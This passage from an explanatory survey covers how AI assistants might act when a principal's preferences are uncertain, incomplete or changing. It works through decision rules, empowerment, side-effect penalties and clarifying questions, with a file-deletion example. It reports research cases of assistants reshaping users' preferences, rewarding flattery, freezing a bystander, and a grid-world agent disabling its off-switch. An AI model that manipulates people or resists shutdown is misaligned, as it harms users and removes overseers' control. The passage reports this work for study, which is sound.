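The table applies the two numerical rules to A and B alone, and then again with column C, a legal hold that the principal has never heard of.

| Action | Lowest utility, A and B | Largest regret, A and B | Lowest utility, with C | Largest regret, with C |
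|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −100 | 105 | −100 | 105 |
| Compress | 5 | 4 | −80 | 80 |
| Ask, then act | 4 | 1 | −101 | 101 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When the set contains only A and B, the worst-case assistant again compresses without asking, but the regret-minimising assistant asks. The only option dominance rules out is leaving the drive alone, because compressing is better in both columns. When C is added, the assistant leaves the drive alone under both numerical rules, and dominance no longer rules out any option.

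Dominance requires the fewest assumptions but often leaves more than one option. Benavoli and colleagues have their robot do nothing when its options are incomparable. In the shared-drive example, doing nothing means leaving the files alone, the one option that dominance ruled out. The assistant therefore needs a second rule to choose among the remaining options.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe a rule that keeps every option that is best under at least one function. With only A and B, this rule keeps the options of deleting and compressing but drops asking, since somebody who knew which column applied would never ask. Asking comes back if the set also contains every weighted average of A and B, because asking is best when A's weight is between 25% and about 99%. An engineer who uses this rule therefore has to decide whether to include the averages, even though they add no information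 about the principal. The dominance rule gives the same result either way.

The value of information also depends on the rule. Even if the interruption lost nothing, the worst case for asking would be 5, the same as for compressing, so the worst-case assistant would have no reason to ask. A regret-minimising assistant asks as long as the interruption loses less than 4 units. That limit is close to 3.8, the value of an answer when A had a probability of 95%. But if A had a probability of only 5%, so that the files were almost certainly needed, an answer would be worth just 0.2, and the assistant would still ask because it has no probabilities with which to tell the two situations apart.

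Without probabilities, the assistant's choice depends on which functions are in the set. Nearly any folder could be under a legal hold, so an assistant that always includes C will almost never clear anything. If A and B keep their odds of 19 to 1, a probabilistic assistant would still ask when the probability of C was below about 8%, and would leave the drive alone above that. Leaving C out brings back the risk that the assistant deletes evidence. Deciding which possibilities are too remote to include therefore requires a judgement about probability.

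### Numbers without a common scale

The numerical rules have another problem when the gap is in the principal's own values. They compare numbers from different functions, and the set model gives no reason to think those numbers are on the same scale. Dividing every number in column B by 200 doesn't change how B ranks anything, including gambles. But it lowers the regret for deleting under B from 105 to about 0.5, so the regret-minimising assistant now deletes the files. The worst-case rule also depends on where zero is set, as it did for the robot that came across lava. Adding 200 to every number in column B makes deleting the option with the best worst case.

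This is harmless for the project files because the columns describe one person's interests under different facts, so their numbers are comparable. Privacy and the historical record have no common scale, and any scale the engineer picks sets their relative weight.

Spizzirri argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem. When the system acts, it has to weight the objectives implicitly, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which isn't practical for a system that makes many decisions. Those are the options, but they aren't equally bad. If the principal really has no preference between keeping and deleting the folder, an arbitrary choice doesn't wrong her by her own standards, at least when the assistant can reverse it. Deletion is permanent, so the assistant could ask her first. Her reply would be a decision about this folder, and the assistant shouldn't treat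 it as a report of a ranking she already had.

### Can someone exploit incomplete preferences?

The classic objection to incomplete preferences is that they let other people take your money. In the earlier example, a person can't rank staying in a poor democracy against moving to a rich country without political freedom. She agrees to move, since moving isn't worse. Later someone offers to bring her home for $1,000. Being at home with $1,000 less isn't worse than living abroad either, so she accepts and ends up back where she started, $1,000 poorer.

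Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most extensive version of this argument, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published in 2022. They side with a reply by Elliott Thornley, who points out that the argument depends on how the person may choose when offers come one after another. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down staying at home with all her money, so she refuses the trip back and remains abroad, which she doesn't consider worse. Sami Petersen has formalized such a policy and argues that it protects people with incomplete preferences from any exploitation of this kind.

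The policy requires her to take her past into account. Someone born abroad could reasonably pay the $1,000, even though both of them face the same two options. Gustafsson's argument rules this out because it relies on the principle that only the options still ahead should matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies give good reason to doubt that principle. They also note that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences.

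An assistant that follows the policy for its principal has to remember what it has turned down. If it starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, a series of offers could still leave the principal worse off.

### Experiments with worst-case agents

Most recent work on acting without probabilities concerns uncertainty about the world. For example, Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version for simple decision problems.

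Their agent keeps a set of evaluators and values a plan by the lowest result:

minimum over the set of ( λ · E_μ[f] + b )

Here *f* is the total reward from a sequence of events, μ is a probability distribution over such sequences, and λ is a weight. When an observation rules out some of the possible sequences, the agent adds to *b* the reward it expected from them instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. The agent can average over possibilities that have sensible probabilities and use the worst case only for the others. If every possibility has a probability, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

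Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on two problems. In the first, the agent chose repeatedly among actions with uncertain payoffs, and some of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents. The second was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave another $1,000 behind. The agent chose the strategy that earns the most.

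Both tests involve uncertainty about how the environment behaves, not about anyone's goals. The results suggest that worst-case reasoning can work in small problems. They don't show that it is a good way to deal with gaps in a principal's preferences, which observation can't fill.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a learner that knows the reward function from the start but is uncertain about its environment. Each of its hypotheses describes the environment only partly, and an adversary fills in the rest. The learner tries to match the reward it could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was right. For one class of problems, the paper gives a fast algorithm whose total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for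 them is very unlikely. The result offers some hope that a worst-case agent needn't stay cautious forever, because it can learn which dangers are real. But it learns by trying actions repeatedly, which is impossible for an action like deleting the only copy of a file.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

A principal may be able to rank every outcome at any given moment, yet change that ranking over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier or later instruction. It may also have helped change her preferences, for instance by soothing her worries about her health.

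Carroll and colleagues extend the usual planning problem by adding θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action *a* can change the person who will judge it as well as the state of the world *s*. They count it as influence if θ develops differently from how it would have developed had the assistant done nothing.

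Two of their examples show most of the difficulties. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the assistant shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. Derek, whom they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. With the assistant's encouragement he would become one, but he would then hate that life and score it at −10 per step.

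The designer has to choose whose reward function judges each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Who judges the assistant's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | The assistant converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | One step is enough reason to convert Bob |
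| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in early views, and keeps Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping her improve on that, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with all influence forbidden | Inaction is the only optimal policy in most of the examples |
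| Myopic reward | The person now, with the future ignored | Less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, compared with inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Some familiar systems come close to these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. Training can therefore reward a chatbot for winning them over, including by flattery. Carroll and colleagues say that these analogies depend on simplifications.

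An assistant that optimizes initial reward, meaning the preferences a person has when it learns them, can still change that person. Pursuing Derek's first ambition happens to turn him into someone who no longer has it, even though the objective seems safe because the assistant gains nothing by making him easier to please. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, the same objective leads it to keep him one. If he later changed his mind, the assistant would try to change it back.

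Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, applies the set model to all the people the principal could become. A policy qualifies only if every one of them finds it at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. The designer then picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one of them without making it worse for another. In the shared drive example, with columns A and B in the set, this test excludes deleting, which loses 100 under B, and allows compressing or asking. It also keeps an undecided assistant from choosing the worst available option by default. If C is added to the set, only leaving the drive alone passes. In Bob's case, too, only doing nothing passes, because no amount of conspiracy content suits both versions of him.

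Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't reliably help either. A short horizon makes slow influence impossible or unrewarding, but it also leaves out delayed harm, as when clickbait attracts a reader today and loses her trust next month. Carroll and colleagues study a simple model in which a person can move from one cognitive state to another but not back. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, real-time reward favours influence if the changed person would have a higher average reward than the original could.

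The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable. Suppose the assistant gets Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but most people would judge the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between assistants that do very little and assistants that rest on a contestable view of which influence is legitimate. Their examples prove that each objective can fail even when the assistant knows every reward function and how each one changes, but they don't measure how often real systems face such cases. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people don't need to settle these questions before helping friends who change.

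Gaps in the assistant's own preferences might remove one incentive to influence people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that is rewarded for how well it fulfils each request and tries to maximize its total reward over time. This assistant would gain by persuading its principal to make easier requests. They suggest giving it a complete ranking only among futures with the same sequence of requests. It would then still have a reason to fulfil each request well, but no preference about which requests it gets. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

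### People who are still learning what they like

Preferences can also appear to change when they don't. A film fan who tries several genres before settling on thrillers may have liked thrillers best from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a person's true reward function is fixed, but she has to discover it by trying things and seeing how much she likes them. An observer tries to infer the rewards from her actions alone.

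What the observer can learn depends on how the principal learns. The paper first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can easily find her best option by guessing that it is whatever she did last. The total shortfall from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the limit on her own total shortfall, or, if there are several situations to track, at most the number of situations more.

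The observer can't recover the rewards themselves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inference, there is a no-regret learner for whom the average error never shrinks. Suppose the principal experiments for a few months and then compresses every old folder. The assistant can safely conclude that compressing suits her best. But a person who settles on the best option gives no further evidence about how bad the others are, so the assistant can't tell whether deleting would lose 4 units or 105, which it would need to know if compression stopped working.

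The paper also considers a learner who keeps making Boltzmann-style errors while her estimates of the rewards approach the truth. She reveals more because she still occasionally chooses worse options, which lets the observer infer the rewards from how often she makes each choice. Her early experiments distort these frequencies, but they matter less as the record grows. The average error in the inferred rewards shrinks over time, provided the observer fixes the rewards' overall level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues only conjecture that some method can also match her long-run choice probabilities at the rate they expect.

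These results apply to an observer who only watches. A film service also decides what to suggest, so it affects what the fan discovers about her own taste. If it shows her mostly thrillers, she may settle on them without finding out that she would have preferred comedies. If her taste is still forming, there may be no fixed reward function for the estimates to approach. Her later choices would then be evidence about the service's suggestions as much as about her.

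## Can an AI help without inferring goals at all?

A person who is still finding out what she likes has a reason to keep her options open, and so does an assistant acting for her. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, put this reason into mathematical form. In his model, a person first chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and picks one option from it later. A menu is always at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined can be better than either alone. Kreps proves that, given one further condition, such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes:

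V(M) = Σ_t max over x in M of u_t(x)

Here each *t* is a taste she might turn out to have, and u_t(x) is the value of option *x* under taste *t*, weighted by how likely that taste is.

Suppose the principal will decide by next month whether she wants the folder of old team photographs kept, or deleted for privacy. The two are equally likely, and getting what she wants is worth 8. If the assistant deletes the folder today, next month's menu contains only "deleted" and is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. If it leaves the folder alone, the menu contains both "kept" and "deleted" and is worth 8. The assistant can tell that waiting is better without predicting her decision.

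But Kreps's formula still requires a list of possible future tastes, and an option adds no value to a menu if the person wouldn't choose it under any of those tastes. Some researchers have tried to do without the list.

### Measuring a person's influence

Empowerment, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens later:

max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

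A is her next few actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

Suppose she is in a room with one door and can either stay or try to leave. If the door is locked, she remains in the room whatever she does, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If it is unlocked, her action determines whether she ends up inside or outside, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the door jams half the time, her empowerment is about 0.32 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach.

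In the shared drive example, the assistant's choice depends on how many actions ahead it looks. Suppose the drive is full, and deleting an old folder would make room for one of three new projects. If the assistant leaves the folder alone, the principal's next action can lead to two states (folder kept or folder deleted), which is 1 bit. If the assistant deletes it, she can save one of the three projects or none, which is four states, or 2 bits. An assistant that looks one action ahead therefore deletes the folder. With two actions, she could delete the folder herself and then save a project, so leaving it alone gives her five reachable states, or 2.3 bits. An assistant that looks two actions ahead therefore leaves it alone. These figures are the same whether the folder holds junk, a colleague's work or evidence.

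### Training an assistant to raise empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called effective empowerment, which is calculated from the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviours. It is 0.47 bits for someone who walks through the unlocked door 10% of the time and zero for someone who never tries the handle, whether or not the door is locked.

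Their assistant learns to estimate how likely a later state s⁺ is, once with knowledge of the person's current action a_H and once without it. Its reward is the difference:

log P(s⁺ | s, a_H) − log P(s⁺ | s)

On average, this equals the mutual information. Estimating these probabilities directly is hard when the state is an image, so the researchers train neural networks to pick out the state that followed an action from a batch that also contains other states. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to maximise the total reward over time, so it can earn reward by fetching a key now if the person will need it later.

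Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what people want. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is the total effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward and β is how reliably she chooses. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward. But J is an average over possible goals, and the proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. It also assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and that every state is reachable. An individual's goals are rarely spread like that, so the theorem gives her no guarantee.

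The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program that imitated human players. The table gives the average score in three kitchens. AvE is an earlier empowerment method.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
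| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

These scores are good evidence that the new method improves on AvE, but weak evidence against inferring goals. The reward-inference assistant did no better than a random one in two kitchens and barely better in the third, so a stronger one might have beaten the new method. The tests also didn't involve real people.

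### Writing only the predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. These assistants often guess right for a few lines and then build the wrong thing. Ellis and colleagues reason that a programmer has little influence on the result when she types something predictable, so the assistant should write that part and stop where she has a real decision to make.

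The training examples come from existing programs, each cut at a random point. A language model estimates how probable the rest of the program is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens (short chunks of text) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant stops after the third token. This is a loose stand-in for empowerment. The probability of the text gives a rough, one-sample estimate of an upper bound on the programmer's influence.

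The researchers trained their assistants on a language model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems, then tested them on 554 other problems with a second model playing the programmer. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. The alternatives included untrained assistants and ones trained to write a fixed number of tokens. With a bigger Llama model as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the advantage was smaller, at 21.8% against 19.8%, which is within the margin of error. The reported results don't include a simulated programmer working alone, so some of the gain may come from hindering the programmer less than the alternatives did.

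Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would rather use the empowerment assistant than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be chance. Its suggestions were about half as long and came less often, so people may simply have preferred shorter, less frequent suggestions. The study didn't include an assistant that asks questions or keeps track of possible goals.

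The method also involves inferring goals more than its description suggests. The assistant was instructed to infer what the programmer wanted to write next, and a model that predicts people's code well has presumably learned a lot about what programmers are usually trying to do.

### Penalising large changes

A more cautious approach keeps the stated task and penalises side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call theirs attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a main reward R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal *i*, the assistant learns Q_i, how well it could pursue that goal after a given action. It then maximises

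R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in the assistant's abilities, as a share of what they would have been.

Suppose the assistant's main reward is 10 for deleting the old files, 6 for compressing them and 0 for doing nothing, and that there are three auxiliary goals. If the assistant does nothing, it could achieve 10, 4 and 6 on those goals, which sum to 20. After deleting, it could achieve 0, 10 and 3, a total change of 19. After compressing, it could achieve 9, 7 and 6, a total change of 4. The penalty is λ times the total change divided by 20, so deleting is worth 10 − 0.95λ and compressing is worth 6 − 0.2λ. The assistant deletes if λ is below about 5.3, compresses if λ is between 5.3 and 30, and does nothing if λ is above 30.

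The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an assistant about to be switched off could greatly increase its abilities by disabling the switch. In tests on five small grid worlds, a version that penalised only losses did disable it. The full version, which simulated nine steps ahead, got the best possible result in all five tests, although in the off-switch test that meant being switched off before it reached its goal. An ordinary learner failed three of the tests, in one case by pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent this, which suggests that very different goals often depend on the same abilities.

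The method protects the assistant's own abilities, on the theory that people can then correct it and have it do the right thing. An assistant with access to a backup might therefore treat deleting files as nearly harmless. That would be fine if the principal noticed and asked for the files back, but she might not notice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that the method gives designers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often violations will occur. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the assistant does something useful, which at least makes the early mistakes cautious.

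### Goals that close options

People often want things that leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason. Even someone who asks an assistant to "free up space" is giving up the option of reading some files.

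People sometimes want fewer options for their own good, but empowerment doesn't allow for this. A man who eats crisps every night might prefer a cupboard with only apples to one with apples and crisps. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's theory to include people who would rather commit themselves in some situations.

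Proponents answer that effective empowerment covers only what the person actually does, so an assistant needn't preserve options she never uses. This helps with the junk on the drive, but not with the man and his crisps if he gives in every other night, because his choices then have plenty of influence on what happens to the crisps. It also doesn't help with a first child, because there is no past behaviour to go on. The coding assistant is easier to defend, because it stops at decisions and leaves them to the programmer, who can close off whatever options she likes. But an assistant of that kind offers little to someone who wants help closing an option.

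### Whose options, and which ones?

Raising one person's empowerment can lower another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in each of 400 randomly generated 5 × 5 grids with movable boxes. They trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of grids in which each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random.

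| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of the harm came from inaction. In one grid, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it did nothing for the user. The 96% figure came from an assistant that froze the bystander whenever he moved near the user. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat his movements as noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze him because it already modeled his movements as random.

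So assistants that infer goals can have this problem too, and in these grids they sometimes did much worse. The percentages count any loss, however small, and the simulated bystanders never adapted or complained. An assistant trained to raise both people's empowerment equally often left bystanders better off but significantly reduced the user's reward, so somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets.

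In the shared drive example, this is column B. If the old files belong to a colleague and the principal never opens them, they add nothing to her effective empowerment. Freeing the space they occupy would increase it, so an assistant that counts only her options has a reason to delete them.

Even when an assistant is helping only one person, somebody has to decide which options count. Suppose the assistant can either unlock the door of that person's room or install a lamp with 1,024 colours. The door is worth 1 bit and the lamp 10, so the assistant installs the lamp. A designer can fix this by leaving colours out of the state description, but that requires judging that people care more about leaving a room than about its exact shade of lighting. Turner and colleagues similarly complain that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. Their own method could also depend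 on a designer's judgment. They speculate that where the assistant can see only part of its environment, a few auxiliary goals somewhat relevant to the task would be enough to make it cautious, and a designer would have to choose those goals.

Proponents again answer that options should be measured by what people actually do, which would discount a lamp that nobody touches. But this measure relies on behaviour, the same evidence that goal inference uses. Ellis and colleagues themselves describe empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward function in an assistance game. That claim is more modest than claiming to do without goals, and easier to defend, because a crude, general assumption about what people want may be safer than a detailed guess about one person.

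### Following the norms of a role

A records clerk can know that she mustn't shred documents under a legal hold without knowing what her manager wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems work in much the same way. The people affected would negotiate and agree on standards suited to an assistant's role, and the assistant would follow those standards instead of matching a person's preferences.

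Preferences change and have gaps, so they often don't settle what an assistant should do. They can also result from pressure or addiction, and some are unacceptable because acting on them would harm other people. Standards for a role can cover all these cases. A company might agree, for example, that nobody deletes a colleague's files without asking, and that team photographs are kept for two years and then deleted. With the second rule, an assistant can decide what to do with a folder of team photographs without assuming that its principal secretly ranks privacy against keeping a record.

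Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already align AI with standards to some extent. When people compare chatbot responses for RLHF, they usually judge how well each response meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than which one they would want as users. Calling the result "human preferences" hides the choice of standard.

This is a philosophical argument, and the researchers offer no experiment comparing a role-based assistant with one that infers goals. Written norms also have gaps, for the same reasons contracts do, and people may disagree about them. An employer might want the assistant to report an employee's mistakes, while the employee wants it to be discreet.

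Norms also don't remove the need to understand the principal. They can rule out deleting evidence, but a clerk told to "free up space" still has to work out which folders her manager means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this. They think an assistant that serves someone across many parts of life will have to learn how that person's preferences arise from her values.

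## How well do language-model assistants infer intent, and when should they ask?

Most of the assistants in the experiments so far could consider only a fixed set of goals supplied by a designer, whereas a clerk told to "free up space" can think of meanings that nobody listed for her. Language models make the set more flexible, because a goal can be any sentence the model can write. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses this flexibility in REVOIR ("rational enquiry via value-of-information reasoning"), an assistant that decides for itself when to ask a question. REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game in which only the user knows the goal.

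### Goals written as sentences

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times with different actors. REVOIR prompts a language model to propose five different readings of the question and to merge any two that the same answer would satisfy. The model then scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR divides the scores by their total to get weights that add up to one. With three readings, say the 1947 original, the 1994 remake and a 1973 television film, scores of 9, 4 and 2 would become 60%, 27% and 13%.

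The model scores the readings again after each message from the user. If she mentions seeing the film in a cinema in the nineties, the scores might change to 1, 9 and 0, which would give the remake a weight of 90%. The model can also drop readings that no longer fit and add new ones.

REVOIR uses these scores in place of the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so REVOIR could in principle calculate how probable the user's message is under each goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid this because those probabilities often change with typos and text length, which have nothing to do with the goal. However, the scores may not be proportional to probability, so a goal that scores 8 isn't necessarily twice as probable as one that scores 4.

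A model that updates its list during the conversation can fix some omissions. For example, if the principal mentions the company's lawyers, the model may add a legal hold to its list of reasons to keep the old files. But it may never consider the hold if nobody says anything that points to it.

### How REVOIR chooses between asking and acting

Let b(θ) be the weight on goal θ, G(a, θ) the reward for action *a* if θ is the true goal, and C the burden of a message on the user. Acting now is worth

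R(b) = max over a of [ Σ_θ b(θ) · G(a, θ) − C(a) ]

In the question-answering tests, the "action" is an answer. A language model writes it and then scores it against every goal on the list.

To value a question *q*, REVOIR supposes that each goal in turn is the true one and prompts the model to reply to *q* as a user with that goal would. It updates the weights after each imagined reply and works out how well it could then act:

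V_ask(b) = max over q of E[ V_act(b_reply) − C(q) − C(reply) ]

E averages over the imagined replies, b_reply is the belief after a reply, and V_act is the value of acting on that belief. The model generates five questions at a time, and REVOIR keeps the one with the highest value.

If the conversation ends as soon as the assistant acts, V_act is the same as R. But users can often object to what an assistant has done, and an objection is informative too. In that case

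V_act(b) = R(b) + E[ R(b_correction) − C(correction) ]

where the second term is zero if the user accepts the result. REVOIR asks when V_ask is greater than V_act, and otherwise acts.

On the shared drive, with a 95% chance that the files are junk (column A) and a 5% chance that someone needs them (column B), asking is worth 8.75 and compressing at once is worth 5.95. REVOIR would therefore ask. Now suppose that deleted files go to a recycle bin and the principal always notices if something is missing. The assistant can delete the files, and if she objects, restore them and compress them instead. If her objection and the delay together lose *k* units, this plan is worth

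0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (5 − k) = 9.75 − 0.05k

which is more than 8.75 as long as *k* is below 20. A question interrupts her every time, whereas a correction interrupts her only when the assistant has guessed wrong. Earlier methods for training models to clarify generally assumed that the conversation ended with the assistant's action, so they left this option out.

The argument that free information never hurts depends on the assistant finding the best action once it has the information, which a language model may not do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a bound on the resulting loss. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and each response the model writes after hearing the reply has at least a 50% chance of being within 0.05 of the best possible. If the model writes one response, the average shortfall could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.53. If it writes five and picks the best, the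 limit falls to about 0.08. The bound guarantees that a question helps, before counting the interruption, only if a perfect assistant would gain more than this limit from the reply.

### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

Many other methods choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(b) − E[H(b_reply)], where H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

H is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when two goals are equally likely and 0 when the assistant is certain.

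Suppose the assistant could ask the principal either whether anyone needs the old files or whether she wants a summary of the clean-up by email or by chat. It is 95% sure about the files and has no idea which channel she prefers. An answer about the files would reduce its uncertainty by 0.29 bits and an answer about the summary by a full bit, so an assistant that maximises information gain asks about the summary. But if sending the summary the wrong way loses 0.2 units, an answer about it is worth only 0.1 units on average, compared with 3.8 for an answer about the files.

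Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method. If the assistant's only reward is the logarithm of the weight it puts on the true goal, and sending messages carries no penalty, the advantage of asking over acting is exactly the expected information gain. An assistant that maximises information gain therefore behaves as if its only task were to become sure of the user's goal.

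### Tests on ambiguous questions

REVOIR was tested on 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of its possible meanings and the right answer for each meaning. GPT-4o mini played the user, and a judge based on the same model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Messages over a word limit incurred a penalty that grew with their length. REVOIR's own model of the user ran on a different language model with different prompts.

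The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with REVOIR's tightest word limits. ReAct is a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting without keeping explicit beliefs.

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions and corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
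| Ask until confident | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR with information gain | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |

A model given the right answer and asked only to rephrase it scored 0.619, so the range of scores is narrow. With this small model, REVOIR's main advantage over ReAct is that it scores about the same with half as many questions. With looser word limits, REVOIR reached 0.553 after 5.6 questions, while the version that maximised information gain asked nine and never scored above 0.540.

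REVOIR also asked about half as many questions when users could correct its answers, while every other method that asked questions asked more. Its total of questions and corrections rose slightly at the tightest limits, from 1.9 to 2.2, but fell at the looser ones. However, even at the tightest limits it used about 10,600 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ReAct.

More reasoning didn't lead to more questions. When the researchers ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, the model asked for very few clarifications above the "low" setting, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers found similar trends in other reasoning models. They infer that the models use the extra effort to write a better answer without considering whether a question would help. REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini.

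With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, answering at once scored higher than any method that asked questions, except at the lowest reasoning setting. When asked about Santa, the model listed the actors from four versions of the film. This was a good strategy because the judge didn't deduct points for length. An assistant can often cover every interpretation when it only has to supply information, but not when the interpretations require incompatible actions, such as deleting a folder and keeping it.

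The study relies on simulated users, which is a weakness. As a partial check, nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so the experiment probably overstates how often real users would object. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly". The ReAct assistants got visibly worse as such replies became more common.

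### Tests on household planning

In the second test, an assistant had to prepare meals in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and the score was the share of these that the assistant satisfied. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |
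| REVOIR, no examples | 50–52% |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56–59% |

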